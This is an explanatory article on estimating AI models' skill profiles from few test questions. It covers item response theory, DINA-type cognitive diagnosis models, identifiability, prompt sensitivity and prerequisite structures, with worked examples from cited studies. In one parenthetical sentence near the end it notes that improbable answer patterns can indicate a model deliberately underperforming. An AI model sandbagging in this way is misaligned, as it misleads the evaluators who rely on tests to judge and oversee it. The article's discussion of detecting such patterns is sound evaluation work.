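# Diagnostic testing of AI capabilities with few questions, and test-takers that learn or adjust

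## What is a skill profile, and why try to get one from few questions?

A diagnostic test of an AI system estimates which skills the system has and which it lacks. In most AI testing, developers simply run a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right.

Two language models can have the same test score but different weaknesses. Suppose both score 60% on a test of 100 questions, 40 of which need arithmetic. The first fails all 40 arithmetic questions and passes everything else. The second fails 40 questions scattered at random, about 16 of them arithmetic. On another 100-question test with only ten arithmetic questions, the first model would score 90% and the second still about 60%. A developer who knows where the models fail can train the first on arithmetic, but the second model's failures don't point to a particular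 skill to train. Anyone who already suspects arithmetic needs only a few questions to tell the models apart. Five arithmetic questions are nearly enough, because the first model fails all five and the second does so about one time in a hundred (0.4 to the fifth power).

Real systems can be just as uneven. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that solves a complex differential equation and then answers that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. According to *Beyond Scores* (2026), which estimates fine-grained mathematical abilities, developers with only a single score cannot target their improvements, and users cannot pick a model for the abilities their task needs.

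An *item* is one test question or task with a scored outcome, and an *item bank* is the stock of items from which a tester draws a test. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a table of results with 100 language models as rows, 1,000 questions as columns, and a one or a zero in each cell for right or wrong. The usual benchmark score is the average of a row. A column shows which models pass that item, and from this a tester can estimate how hard the item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating these properties from the answers of systems already tested is called *calibration*.

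*Ability* is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain a test-taker's chance of success. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) restricts the term to performance within a specified benchmark domain and testing procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning competence.

A *skill* is a narrower component of competence, such as arithmetic. A *skill profile* lists the skills a test-taker has and lacks, or its level on each. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which tests language models on finance, uses the yes-or-no version from educational testing, with a one or a zero for each skill. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded version. It estimates a level between 0 and 1 on each of 100 skills for 3,811 models, based on their answers to 9,523 items. Its motivating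 example is two models that score 0.63 and 0.65 on a mathematics benchmark but may differ widely in algebra and geometry.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Papers on shorter AI tests have similar titles but different goals. In some, the goal is to predict the score a model would get on the full benchmark. In others, it is only to rank the models, and in a smaller group, it is to identify which skills a model lacks. A short test can do well at one of these and badly at another.

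*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) shows that a subset of a benchmark's tasks can rank agents well even when it predicts their scores less accurately. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry. Ndzomga cut eight agent benchmarks down to subsets of their tasks and tested how well the subsets reproduced the full results for agents that weren't used to select the tasks. With the best selection method in each of five testing arrangements, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. R², which measures how well the subset predicts the scores themselves (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. This can happen if a new scaffold improves every agent's score by ten points more on the chosen tasks than on the rest, which makes all the predicted scores wrong but leaves the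 ranking unchanged.

Ranking also calls for a different way of allocating questions. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) stop testing once every neighbouring pair in the ranking is either clearly ordered or has reached its question limit, in which case they can report a tie. Models that are far apart therefore need few questions, while close competitors get many, even if nobody cares about their exact scores.

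A test can predict scores and rank models correctly without showing which skills they lack. A short test that gave exactly 60% to each of the two models at the start would predict their scores perfectly and correctly rank them as tied, but it wouldn't reveal the missing arithmetic. So a claim that "20 questions are enough" is incomplete unless it specifies the purpose. SkillEval, for example, is meant for diagnosis. Arda and colleagues report that 20 adaptively chosen answers from a new model give about the same error as 100 random ones, but they measure that error in the benchmark score. Their items involve 1.5 skills each on average, so 20 typical items directly test at most 30 of the 100 skills. Any estimate for the other 70 must rest on something other than the model's own answers to items that need those skills.

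### The two-parameter model

Most of this work starts from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics (the science of mental measurement) that models each answer separately instead of adding answers up. Its workhorse for AI testing is the two-parameter model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker passes the item half the time. Discrimination determines how sharply the probability of passing changes with ability around that point.

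Suppose the models used for calibration have an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an item has b = 1 and a = 2. A model at θ = 1 passes it half the time. An average model, at θ = 0, passes it 12% of the time, and a model at θ = 2 passes it 88% of the time. If a were 0.5 instead, the average model would pass 38% of the time and the model at θ = 2 would pass 62% of the time, so a single answer would do little to distinguish the two. This is why adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the answers so far, favour items with high discrimination and a difficulty near the test-taker's estimated ability.

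The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. A θ of 1.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the items and models that fixed the scale.

If every model answers every item, θ adds little to the plain percentage. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues) fitted the Rasch model, a simpler item response model in which all items discriminate equally, to answers on a dataset called Civil Comments. The estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with average scores and put the models in the same order. θ is more useful when models answer different items. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out, θ stays on a common scale, whereas a raw percentage on an easy set is not comparable with one on a hard set.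 A tester needs that common scale to give each model its own short test and still compare the results.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also give a reason to keep the second parameter, discrimination. Across eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. These differences may average out in a test of several thousand items, but in a test of ten, the choice of items matters a good deal.

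The formula assumes that θ stays fixed during the test and that, given θ, the answers are independent of one another. A language model with frozen weights that gets each item in a fresh session fits the first assumption better than a student who tires during the test, but a system that keeps notes or sees feedback on earlier answers may not. Independence lets the estimator multiply probabilities, so the chance of passing items 1 and 2 and failing item 3 is P₁ × P₂ × (1 − P₃). Two questions that share an intermediate result are not independent, since an error in the first carries over to the second.

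Once the model that cannot do arithmetic has failed two arithmetic items, a third failure is much more likely than any single θ would imply. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that ability estimates are biased when one ability is fitted to items that need several. Under the Rasch model, only the number of right answers affects the estimate of θ, so the two models with 60% get the same value. A single ability estimate describes how able a model is. Truong and colleagues contrast this with identifying which specific skills it has mastered, which needs a statistical model with a separate term for each skill. Identifying skills also requires a list of them, and there is no agreed list for open-ended AI benchmarks.

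### Why few questions

The most obvious reason to use few questions is money. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the cost of running one configuration once through each of several software benchmarks, using a public leaderboard in June 2026. For three frontier models, a run through SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues to fix) cost between $715 and $935. SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 tasks, cost up to $2,270. A team that tunes an agent tests it again after each change to the prompt, the scaffold or the model, and Shi and colleagues describe dozens of runs in one development cycle. Thirty runs at $760 each would cost $22,800.

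The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 per evaluation for its cheapest benchmark, but omits one model from a web-browsing benchmark because of an expected cost of about $20,000. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so runs need repeating, which raises the cost further. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the leaderboard's total at about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, and estimates that doing each run eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

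Grading a model's answers can cost more than producing them. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $8,000 in model fees per evaluation, according to Hugging Face. Grading adds $1,320 if a cheap language model acts as judge. A stronger judge costs about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is about twice the cost of running the agents.

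Simple question-answering tests are far cheaper per item, but developers repeat them during training. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is on course. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) examined between 61 and 94 checkpoints for each of six models on six benchmarks, which came to over 13 million answers. Hugging Face notes that for small models with many checkpoints, testing can cost more than training.

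Testing time is also limited. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

Two things weaken the case for short tests somewhat. First, they save the least on agent benchmarks, which are the most expensive to run. Hugging Face reports reductions of 100 to 200 times for static question sets, with the ranking nearly intact, but only 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks. Second, calibration requires running many models on the whole item bank. Balkır and colleagues put the break-even point at roughly 70 model evaluations, which fits their set-up, in which calibration used 68 full runs (17 models at four settings each) and each later test used 2% of the items. A laboratory that wants to test three models on a new benchmark would spend more on calibration than it saved. Most of that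 cost disappears if a public leaderboard has already published answers item by item, as with the data behind *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*.

### What changes when the test-takers are models

These methods are not new. Classical test theory, which dates back roughly to Charles Spearman's work in 1904, treats a score as a true value plus error. Its weakness is that the estimate of the true value depends on which questions the examinee got. Item response theory, which goes back to D. N. Lawley in the 1940s and Georg Rasch in 1960, addresses this by giving each question its own parameters. Educational testers then used those parameters to choose questions one at a time, as the GRE and GMAT, admission tests for graduate and business schools, have done for years. Cognitive diagnosis models, which estimate a profile of separate skills, also come from education, where teachers want to know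 what to teach next.

A school test has perhaps 60 items and many thousands of examinees, while AI testing usually involves more questions than test-takers. Truong and Koyejo work with one collection of 217,268 questions and 172 models, and one of Ndzomga's agent benchmarks has 307 tasks and 13 agents. SkillEval covers an exceptionally large number of models, 3,811, but still has more items than models.

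Having many items doesn't compensate for having few models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) confirms in simulations that more items sharpen the estimates of ability, while more models sharpen the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination. If half of all models would pass an item, a sample of 13 models gives its pass rate with a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 100 models the error is 5 points, and with 5,000 examinees it is under 1. Asking the same model again does not help much because, as Takayama and Shimizu stress, it reduces noise in that model's answers but adds no new test-taker. Models from one family may also be so similar that the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

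The estimate of discrimination, a, is affected most. When an item splits a small group of models perfectly, with all the stronger ones passing and all the weaker ones failing, the best-fitting value of a is infinite. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has the same problem and limits it, as other studies do, with prior assumptions that pull extreme values back. The problem is especially serious for short tests, because their designers pick the items with the highest estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their models into two halves and calibrating on each. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% and 38% of that discrimination in the second, respectively.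 With prior assumptions added, they kept 68% and 76%.

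## How can right and wrong answers show which skills are missing?

Cognitive diagnosis models replace the single ability θ with a profile that records whether the test-taker has each skill. Two skills allow four profiles (both, only the first, only the second, neither), and ten skills allow 1,024. For each profile, the model specifies the probability of a right answer to every item. Bayes' rule then uses the observed answers to calculate the probability of each profile.

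### The DINA model

The simplest of these models in common use is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It starts from a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. A 1 means the item requires the skill, and a 0 means it doesn't. Suppose skill A is arithmetic and skill B is reading a bar chart. "What is 17 times 6?" has the row 1, 0. "Which bar is tallest?" has the row 0, 1. "What do the three tallest bars add up to?" requires both skills, so its row is 1, 1.

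Under DINA, a question requires every skill in its row. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, explain that extra skills therefore never make up for a missing one. On the question about the three tallest bars, someone who can add but cannot read charts does no better than someone who can do neither.

Two probabilities for each item allow for noise. The slip, s, is the chance of failing the item despite having all its skills, and the guess, g, is the chance of passing it while lacking at least one. The formula is

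P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the test-taker has every skill in the item's row and 0 otherwise. Those who have all the skills therefore pass with probability 1 − s, and everyone else passes with probability g.

Slips and guesses include more than careless mistakes and lucky answers. A capable model's failure counts as a slip if the model misreads an instruction, reaches its output limit or gives a right answer that the answer key marks wrong. A success counts as a guess if the model has memorised the answer or solves the item by a method that the Q-matrix leaves out.

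### A worked diagnosis

Suppose skills A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, independently of each other, so all four profiles start at 0.25. Every item has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. The model first fails an item that needs both skills. A model with both skills fails it with probability 0.1, and any other model fails it with probability 0.8, so the overall probability of failure is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.625. The probability that the model has both skills falls to 0.025 / 0.625 = 0.04, and each of the other profiles rises to 0.2 / 0.625 = 0.32.

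| Profile | Before the test | After failing the item that needs A and B | After then passing an item that needs only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The probability of having skill A is the sum of the two rows that contain it, 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, and the probability of having B is the same. The tester is now 96% sure that at least one skill is missing but can't tell which.

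The model then passes an item that needs only A. This raises the probability that it has A to about 0.72 and lowers the probability that it has B to about 0.22, although the item doesn't test B. Now that the model probably has A, a lack of B is the most likely explanation for its earlier failure. Without that failure, the same right answer would have left the probability for B at 0.5.

A compound item can show that a skill is missing, but a tester needs single-skill items to find out which one. This difference grows when an item needs more skills and most of them are probably present. With four skills, each with a prior of 0.9 and the same slip and guess probabilities, the chance that at least one is missing starts at 34%. One right answer on an item that needs all four reduces it to 10%. Four right answers on four single-skill items reduce it to 9%, so the compound item is nearly as informative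 with a quarter of the questions. If the model fails the compound item, the chance that at least one skill is missing rises to 81%, but each skill is still 77% likely to be present. A tester who expects few gaps can start with compound items and use single-skill items only to follow up failures.

These numbers depend heavily on the slip. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 hard mathematics problems, with 28 skills and a Q-matrix they estimated partly from the data. The average guess was 0.15, but the average slip was about one half. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, two failures on single-skill items lower the probability that a model has the skill from 0.5 to below 0.05. With the averages from the paper, the same drop takes six failures.

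A slip of one half probably reflects the difficulty of the problems, since the models solved only 26% of them on average. DINA has no separate term for difficulty. If the Q-matrix has a single column for both easy and olympiad-level modular arithmetic, and a model can do only the easy kind, the hard items must have a high slip. Splitting the skill into narrower ones would lower the slip but require more columns and more items.

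### When one skill can replace another

The "and" rule is wrong for tasks that need only one of several skills. For example, a language model that can run code may multiply two large numbers either directly or by writing a short program. In the DINO model (the "O" stands for "or"), a test-taker with at least one of the listed skills passes with probability 1 − s. According to *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019), the "or" rule is common in psychiatry, where a symptom may come from any one of several disorders.

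The choice of rule changes how much an answer shifts the probability that the model has each skill. In the example above, failing the item that needed both A and B lowered that probability to 0.36 for each skill. Under the "or" rule, the same failure lowers it to 0.18, because a model that fails probably has neither skill. A right answer is less informative under the "or" rule, raising each probability to 0.62, compared with 0.73 under the "and" rule.

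Many tasks lie between the two, and an AI model with half of the skills does better on them than one with none. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Shang, Erosheva and Xu, 2021) describes G-DINA, a generalised statistical model with a separate term for each skill an item needs and for each combination of those skills. An item that needs two skills then has four probabilities of success instead of two, and an item that needs five has 32. Calibrating that many is hard when only a few dozen AI models are available.

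All of these versions treat a skill as either present or absent. Shang and colleagues relax this by giving the test-taker a mastery level d between 0 and 1 on each skill. For an item that needs A and B under the "and" rule, the chance of success becomes

P(correct) = d_A d_B (1 − s) + (1 − d_A d_B) g

If a model's mastery level is 0.7 on both skills, and the item has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is 0.54. Ordinary DINA allows only 0.9 or 0.2 for the same item, so it has to treat a model that passes half of such items as either a master that slipped unusually often or a non-master that guessed right unusually often. On two sets of real school tests, in fraction subtraction and English, partial mastery fitted the answers better and changed some conclusions about which skills students had.

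The graded profiles of Arda and colleagues use the same idea, but with a neural network instead of the formula. Within each language model, the estimated skill levels were compared with the model's accuracy on each skill, using items left out of the fitting. The correlation averaged 0.73 across models. This is good evidence that the levels carry real information about a model's skills, but it doesn't show that any one of the 100 levels is accurate for a particular model.

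### When a test can identify a profile at all

Some tests cannot separate certain skill profiles, however many items they contain. Suppose every item that needs skill B also needs skill A. A model with only B then has the same chance of passing each item as a model with neither skill, because both lack A. Under DINA, separating all profiles requires at least one single-skill item for each skill.

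A famous data set on fraction subtraction, which Shang and colleagues analysed, fails this requirement. It contains 536 middle-school students' answers to 20 problems that involve eight skills. Only two of those skills ever appear alone in its Q-matrix: separating a whole number from a fraction, and subtracting numerators. Because 19 of the 20 problems require subtracting numerators, we can learn almost nothing from the answers of a student who lacks that skill about whether they can find a common denominator.

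Single-skill items are not sufficient if the tester also has to estimate slips, guesses and the share of test-takers with each profile from the same answers. Gu and Xu proved in 2017 exactly what the Q-matrix must then look like:

- every skill has an item that needs it alone;
- at least three items need each skill;
- after setting aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

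They illustrate the last condition with a ten-item test in which one item needs only skill A, one needs only skill B and eight need both. They simulated 100,000 test-takers, with a true guessing probability of 0.2 on every item. Two sets of estimates tied for the best fit. One put the guessing probabilities on the two single-skill items at 0.20 each, and the other put them at 0.32 and 0.05, with slightly different shares of test-takers in each skill profile. The eight items that need both skills separate test-takers who have both from everyone else, but don't distinguish among the rest. Five unknown quantities therefore depend on the two single-skill items, which supply only four equations. By Gu and Xu's theorem, adding one more item that needs only A would solve the problem, whereas adding another 100,000 test-takers would not.

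The conditions are stricter if the Q-matrix is unknown. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix (2018)* proves that the data cannot determine the Q-matrix and the other parameters together if any skill is required by only one item. Knowing that some skills are prerequisites for others can loosen the conditions, because it rules out some skill profiles.

Identifiability concerns what answers from unlimited test-takers could reveal, so it does not guarantee a reliable profile for one new model. Even when the slip and guess rates are known exactly (again 0.1 and 0.2), passing one single-skill item raises the probability that the model has that skill only from 0.5 to 0.82.

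*From Scores to Skills* tested 30 language models on 210 accounting questions, three for each of 70 concepts. Three annotators in finance, from an undergraduate to an associate professor, wrote the questions and then checked one another's labels. Some of the profiles separate models with similar benchmark scores. Doubao was stronger on Chinese regulations, for example, and Gemini on leases and debt restructuring. But with only three questions per concept, some results will be wrong. If the slip probability is 0.1 and the guess probability is 0.2, counting a skill as present when at least two of three answers are right misses 3% of the skills a model has and credits it with 10% of those it lacks. For a model that has half of the 70 skills, this rule will misclassify about five of the 70, even with a perfect Q-matrix.

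### A diagnosis of language models in medicine

In *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive diagnosis to 41 language models. They used 2,809 five-option multiple-choice questions from a Chinese test bank for medical students at the end of their fourth year. Medical experts had labelled each question with one to three of 22 specialties, such as cardiology or dermatology, and these labels formed the Q-matrix.

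Forty-one models are far too few to estimate slip and guess rates for each of 2,809 items, so Zheng and colleagues used a non-parametric method. For each profile, it works out the ideal answers, which a test-taker with that profile would give if they never slipped or guessed. It then assigns each model to the profile whose ideal answers are closest to the model's own. The basic version measures closeness by counting mismatches. This works even for a single test-taker, because it needs no calibration.

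The basic version can also end in a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe a student who passes an item on reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) and an item on drug treatment but fails an item that combines them. The student's answers are one mismatch away from each of three profiles: both skills, only the first, and only the second. Counting mismatches therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the student has both skills and struggles to integrate them. DINA, with the slip and guess used above, gives the profile with both skills a probability of only 0.20. The ability to combine the two skills would have to be a separate skill, with its own column and items.

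Every model had between 17 and 20 of the 22 specialties. All 41 models had the same 15, including cardiology, dermatology and endocrinology. None had liver disorders or the category that combines ECGs, hypertension and blood lipids. The models differed only on the remaining five specialties, of which radiology was the least common, at 88% of models. The number of specialties a model had correlated at 0.69 with its total score. Zheng and colleagues conclude that high scores can hide dangerous gaps, and they warn hospitals against using the models for liver disease.

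There are several reasons to doubt these profiles. OpenAI's o1 answered 91% of the questions correctly, yet its profile shows only a few more specialties than that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters and one of the lowest total scores. The specialties that separate models also have very few questions, with three each in radiology and neuroscience and six in pharmacology. The question counts for the 22 specialties add up to 2,856, only 47 more than the number of questions, so at least 98% of the questions have a single label. Since almost no questions combine specialties for a diagnosis model to separate, the method amounts to a weighted majority vote within each specialty.

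The weights may explain the strangest results. Each item has a weight of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of models that pass it. The formula is undefined when all models pass an item or all fail it, so Zheng and colleagues substitute 0.0001 in those cases, which produces a weight of about 10,000. With 41 models, no other item can have a weight above about 42. If they applied the formula as printed, one liver question with a wrong answer key, which every model was therefore marked as failing, could outweigh the other 14 liver questions and make the specialty look missing in all 41 models. Likewise, one easy question that every model passed could get a very weak model credited with a whole specialty. The plain percentage correct on the 15 liver questions would show whether the gap is real.

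*Cognitive diagnostic modelling in healthcare professions education* advises against retrofitting, which means fitting a Q-matrix to existing items, because errors in the matrix's skill labels carry over into the diagnosis. The medical question bank existed before the diagnostic study, and its labels name subjects rather than steps in solving a problem. A test-taker may miss a question about drug doses in liver disease because it lacks pharmacology, or even arithmetic, and the wrong answer would still count against liver disorders. The finance test avoids part of this problem because its questions were written for the concepts.

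### Having a skill and using it

Zheng and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and required answers in JSON, a structured text format. They list this as a limitation because other prompts might have produced different profiles. In the Q-matrix, "can answer in this format" would be an extra skill that every item requires. A model without it fails every item, so the test can't show what medicine the model knows, just as the fraction test can't show the other skills of a student who cannot subtract numerators.

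Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, applies this distinction to AI and argues that a single success or failure does not prove whether a model has a capacity. In its example, a base model (one without training to follow instructions) cannot answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required format, but assigns a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

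Sensitivity to wording is common enough to affect a short test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs (2025)* reworded multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, and on average the same model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of them. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests (2025)* found that rewording science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models (about seven billion parameters each) by 6 to 10 percentage points.

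Memorisation would explain part of that drop, since a model that has seen a question in training may recognise only the original wording. But it cannot explain why models in *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* often failed the original question and passed a paraphrase. The language of the instructions also matters. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability (2026)* tested grammatical knowledge and found that instructions in the language being tested revealed knowledge that English instructions did not, especially for languages with little training data.

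If a model has a skill but cannot use it under one prompt format, DINA can only count the resulting failures as slips, which it treats as independent. Ten failures in that format give no more evidence than one, but DINA multiplies ten slip probabilities of 0.1 and rates the skill as almost certainly missing. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help either, particularly when the model always gives its most probable answer, as in the medical study.

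A definition of lacking a skill must therefore specify a set of wordings and formats. A reasonable one is that a model lacks a skill if its success rate on items that need the skill stays near the guess rate under every wording and format in the set. If its success rate is high under some wordings and near the guess rate under others, the model has the skill but uses it unreliably.

Rewording a failed item can separate the two cases. Suppose a model fails an item that needs only arithmetic, and the tester asks it again in five other wordings. Three possibilities have equal prior probability. A model without the skill passes each wording with probability 0.2. A model that can use the skill under any wording passes each with probability 0.9. A model that can use it under only half of the wordings passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, the same as the partial-mastery formula gives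 for a level of 0.5.

| Rewordings passed | Lacks the skill | Uses it under half of the wordings | Uses it under any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 97% | 3% | below 1% |
| 3 of 5 | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 5 of 5 | below 1% | 28% | 72% |

These figures include the original failure. They are correct only if each rewording gives a fresh chance to guess, which is doubtful when the same tempting wrong option appears every time. Changing the numbers in an arithmetic question, or the order of the options, makes this more likely. But a rewording that makes the question easier, for example by hinting at a missing step, would make a real gap in skill look like a problem with the wording.

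How to score the rewordings depends on the purpose of the test. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing? (2026)* takes the best result over several paraphrases to find out whether a model knows a fact in any form, and notes that an average would measure robustness to wording instead. A developer deciding whether to teach a model arithmetic needs to know whether it has the skill in any form, while a user who words questions in many different ways cares more about the average. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, taking the best result can mistake lucky guesses for skill. A model that lacks the skill but guesses correctly 20% of the time passes at least one of five rewordings 67% of the time. A tester who wants to credit a skill that appears only sometimes should therefore require repeated success under the wording that worked, with new numbers each time.

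## Do prerequisites reduce the number of questions needed?

Testing every skill separately, with several questions for each, makes a test long. The test can be shorter if some skills depend on others. A *prerequisite* is a skill that another skill requires. If addition is a prerequisite of multiplication, a tester who knows that a model can multiply doesn't need to test addition.

In a cognitive diagnosis model such as DINA, a prerequisite rules out some skill profiles. If multiplication requires addition, for example, no profile can have multiplication without addition. Gu and Xu give an example with four skills, where B and C each require A, and D requires both B and C. Only six of the 16 profiles are then possible: no skills, A, AB, AC, ABC and ABCD.

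Two methods from educational testing work this way. *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (Ma, Ouyang and Xu, 2021) describes one of them, the attribute hierarchy method, which Leighton, Gierl and Hunka proposed in 2004. It records the order of the skills in an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each skill and a 1 wherever the row's skill is a direct prerequisite of the column's. Following the 1s from skill to skill also gives the indirect prerequisites, such as A for D. The tester then deletes every profile that has a skill but lacks one of its prerequisites.

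Knowledge space theory is older, dating to work by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne in the 1980s, according to Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* A person's knowledge state is the set of problems or concepts they have mastered, and a state is possible only if it contains the prerequisites of everything in it. The knowledge space is the collection of all possible states. Later versions allow for careless errors and lucky guesses, much as DINA does. Because a state can consist of problems, the theory can work without a Q-matrix, using direct assumptions that anyone who has mastered one problem has also mastered another.

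### Counting the saving

Five unrelated skills allow 32 profiles. If answers contain no errors, a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining profiles, so going from 32 to one takes five answers.

If the five skills form a chain, in which each needs the one before it, only six profiles are possible, one for each number of skills the model can have, from zero to five. A tester can start in the middle, with skill 3. If the model fails, it has zero, one or two skills, and if it passes, it has three, four or five. Either way, at most two more questions identify the profile, for a total of three. Longer chains save more questions. Testing 31 skills takes five questions if they form a chain and 31 if they are unrelated.

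Errors raise all these numbers. Information theory measures an answer in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one profile out of 32 takes 5 bits, and one out of six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6. If slips and guesses both have probability p, one answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per answer gives a minimum for the average length of the test.

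| Chance of a wrong result, each way | Most bits per answer | Minimum average, five unrelated skills | Minimum average, five skills in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 18.0 | 9.3 |

These are lower bounds, and they apply when all profiles start out equally likely and the tester wants to be almost certain of the result. Practical tests need more questions. For five unrelated skills with a 10% error rate, a tester could question each skill until passes and failures differ by two. That takes about 12 questions on average and gets the whole profile right 94% of the time.

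The chain roughly halves the number of questions needed at every error rate, but a chain is the best case. A single prerequisite among five skills still leaves 24 possible profiles, and at a 10% error rate it lowers the minimum number of questions only from 9.4 to 8.6. School mathematics is much closer to the single-prerequisite case than to a chain. Cui and colleagues linked 4,118 school questions to New York State's mathematics standards, which list 480 concepts and the dependencies among them. The questions had an average of 16.4 prerequisite questions each, whereas in a single chain of 4,118 questions the average would be about 2,000.

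### A search along a noisy chain

Suppose a chain runs from counting through addition, multiplication and fractions to linear equations. A model has the first four skills, and each of its answers has a 10% chance of wrongly indicating whether it has the skill being tested. The tester starts by treating each possible number of skills as equally likely, and always asks about the skill whose probability of being present is closest to one half. The numbered columns of the table give the probability that the model has exactly that many skills, counted from the start of the chain.

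| Result | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Fails multiplication (a slip) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Passes addition | 7% | 7% | 64% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Passes a new multiplication item | 3% | 3% | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Passes fractions | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| Fails linear equations | 1% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 74% | 8% |
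| Passes a new fractions item | <1% | <1% | 1% | 1% | 88% | 10% |
| Fails a new equations item | <1% | <1% | 1% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

A tester who trusted every answer would stop after the second question and conclude that the model can add but not multiply. A tester who allows for errors gives that profile a probability of only 64%. Multiplication is then the most uncertain skill, so the tester asks about it again. The model passes, which exactly cancels the earlier failure, and the tester moves up the chain. The test ends after seven questions, including the one on which the model slipped and the one that corrected the slip.

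The second multiplication item has to be a new one, because a model that misread the first would probably misread it again.

### Do AI systems follow human prerequisites?

AI systems often fail easy questions and pass hard ones. One system solved a differential equation but answered that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the answers of 71 language models to 1,100 medical exam questions, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty. OpenAI's codex-mini, one of the best models in the study, correctly answered 88.5% of the easiest questions but 98.1% of those one level harder.

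They also calculated a person-fit statistic, which says how improbable a pattern of answers is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. Improbable patterns were more common among weak models but appeared across the whole range of accuracy. (Such patterns can also be a sign that a model is deliberately underperforming.)

This evidence against prerequisites is weaker than it looks. Many of the reversals that Luo and colleagues list are under three percentage points. With about 220 questions per level, the difference between two scores near 90% has a standard error of about three points, so chance could produce reversals of that size. Some of the improbable patterns may be lucky guesses, because the two-parameter model gives a weak test-taker almost no chance of getting a hard item right, even when the test-taker can pick an option at random. A small coding model, one of the most striking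 cases, did better on medium questions than on easy ones, but it got only 14.8% right overall. It may have failed to give the single-letter answers that the prompt required.

A hard question doesn't necessarily depend on an easier one. Luo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a hard question is one that few models answer correctly. A model can know about a rare skin disease and miss a common fact about the heart, because knowing the first doesn't require knowing the second.

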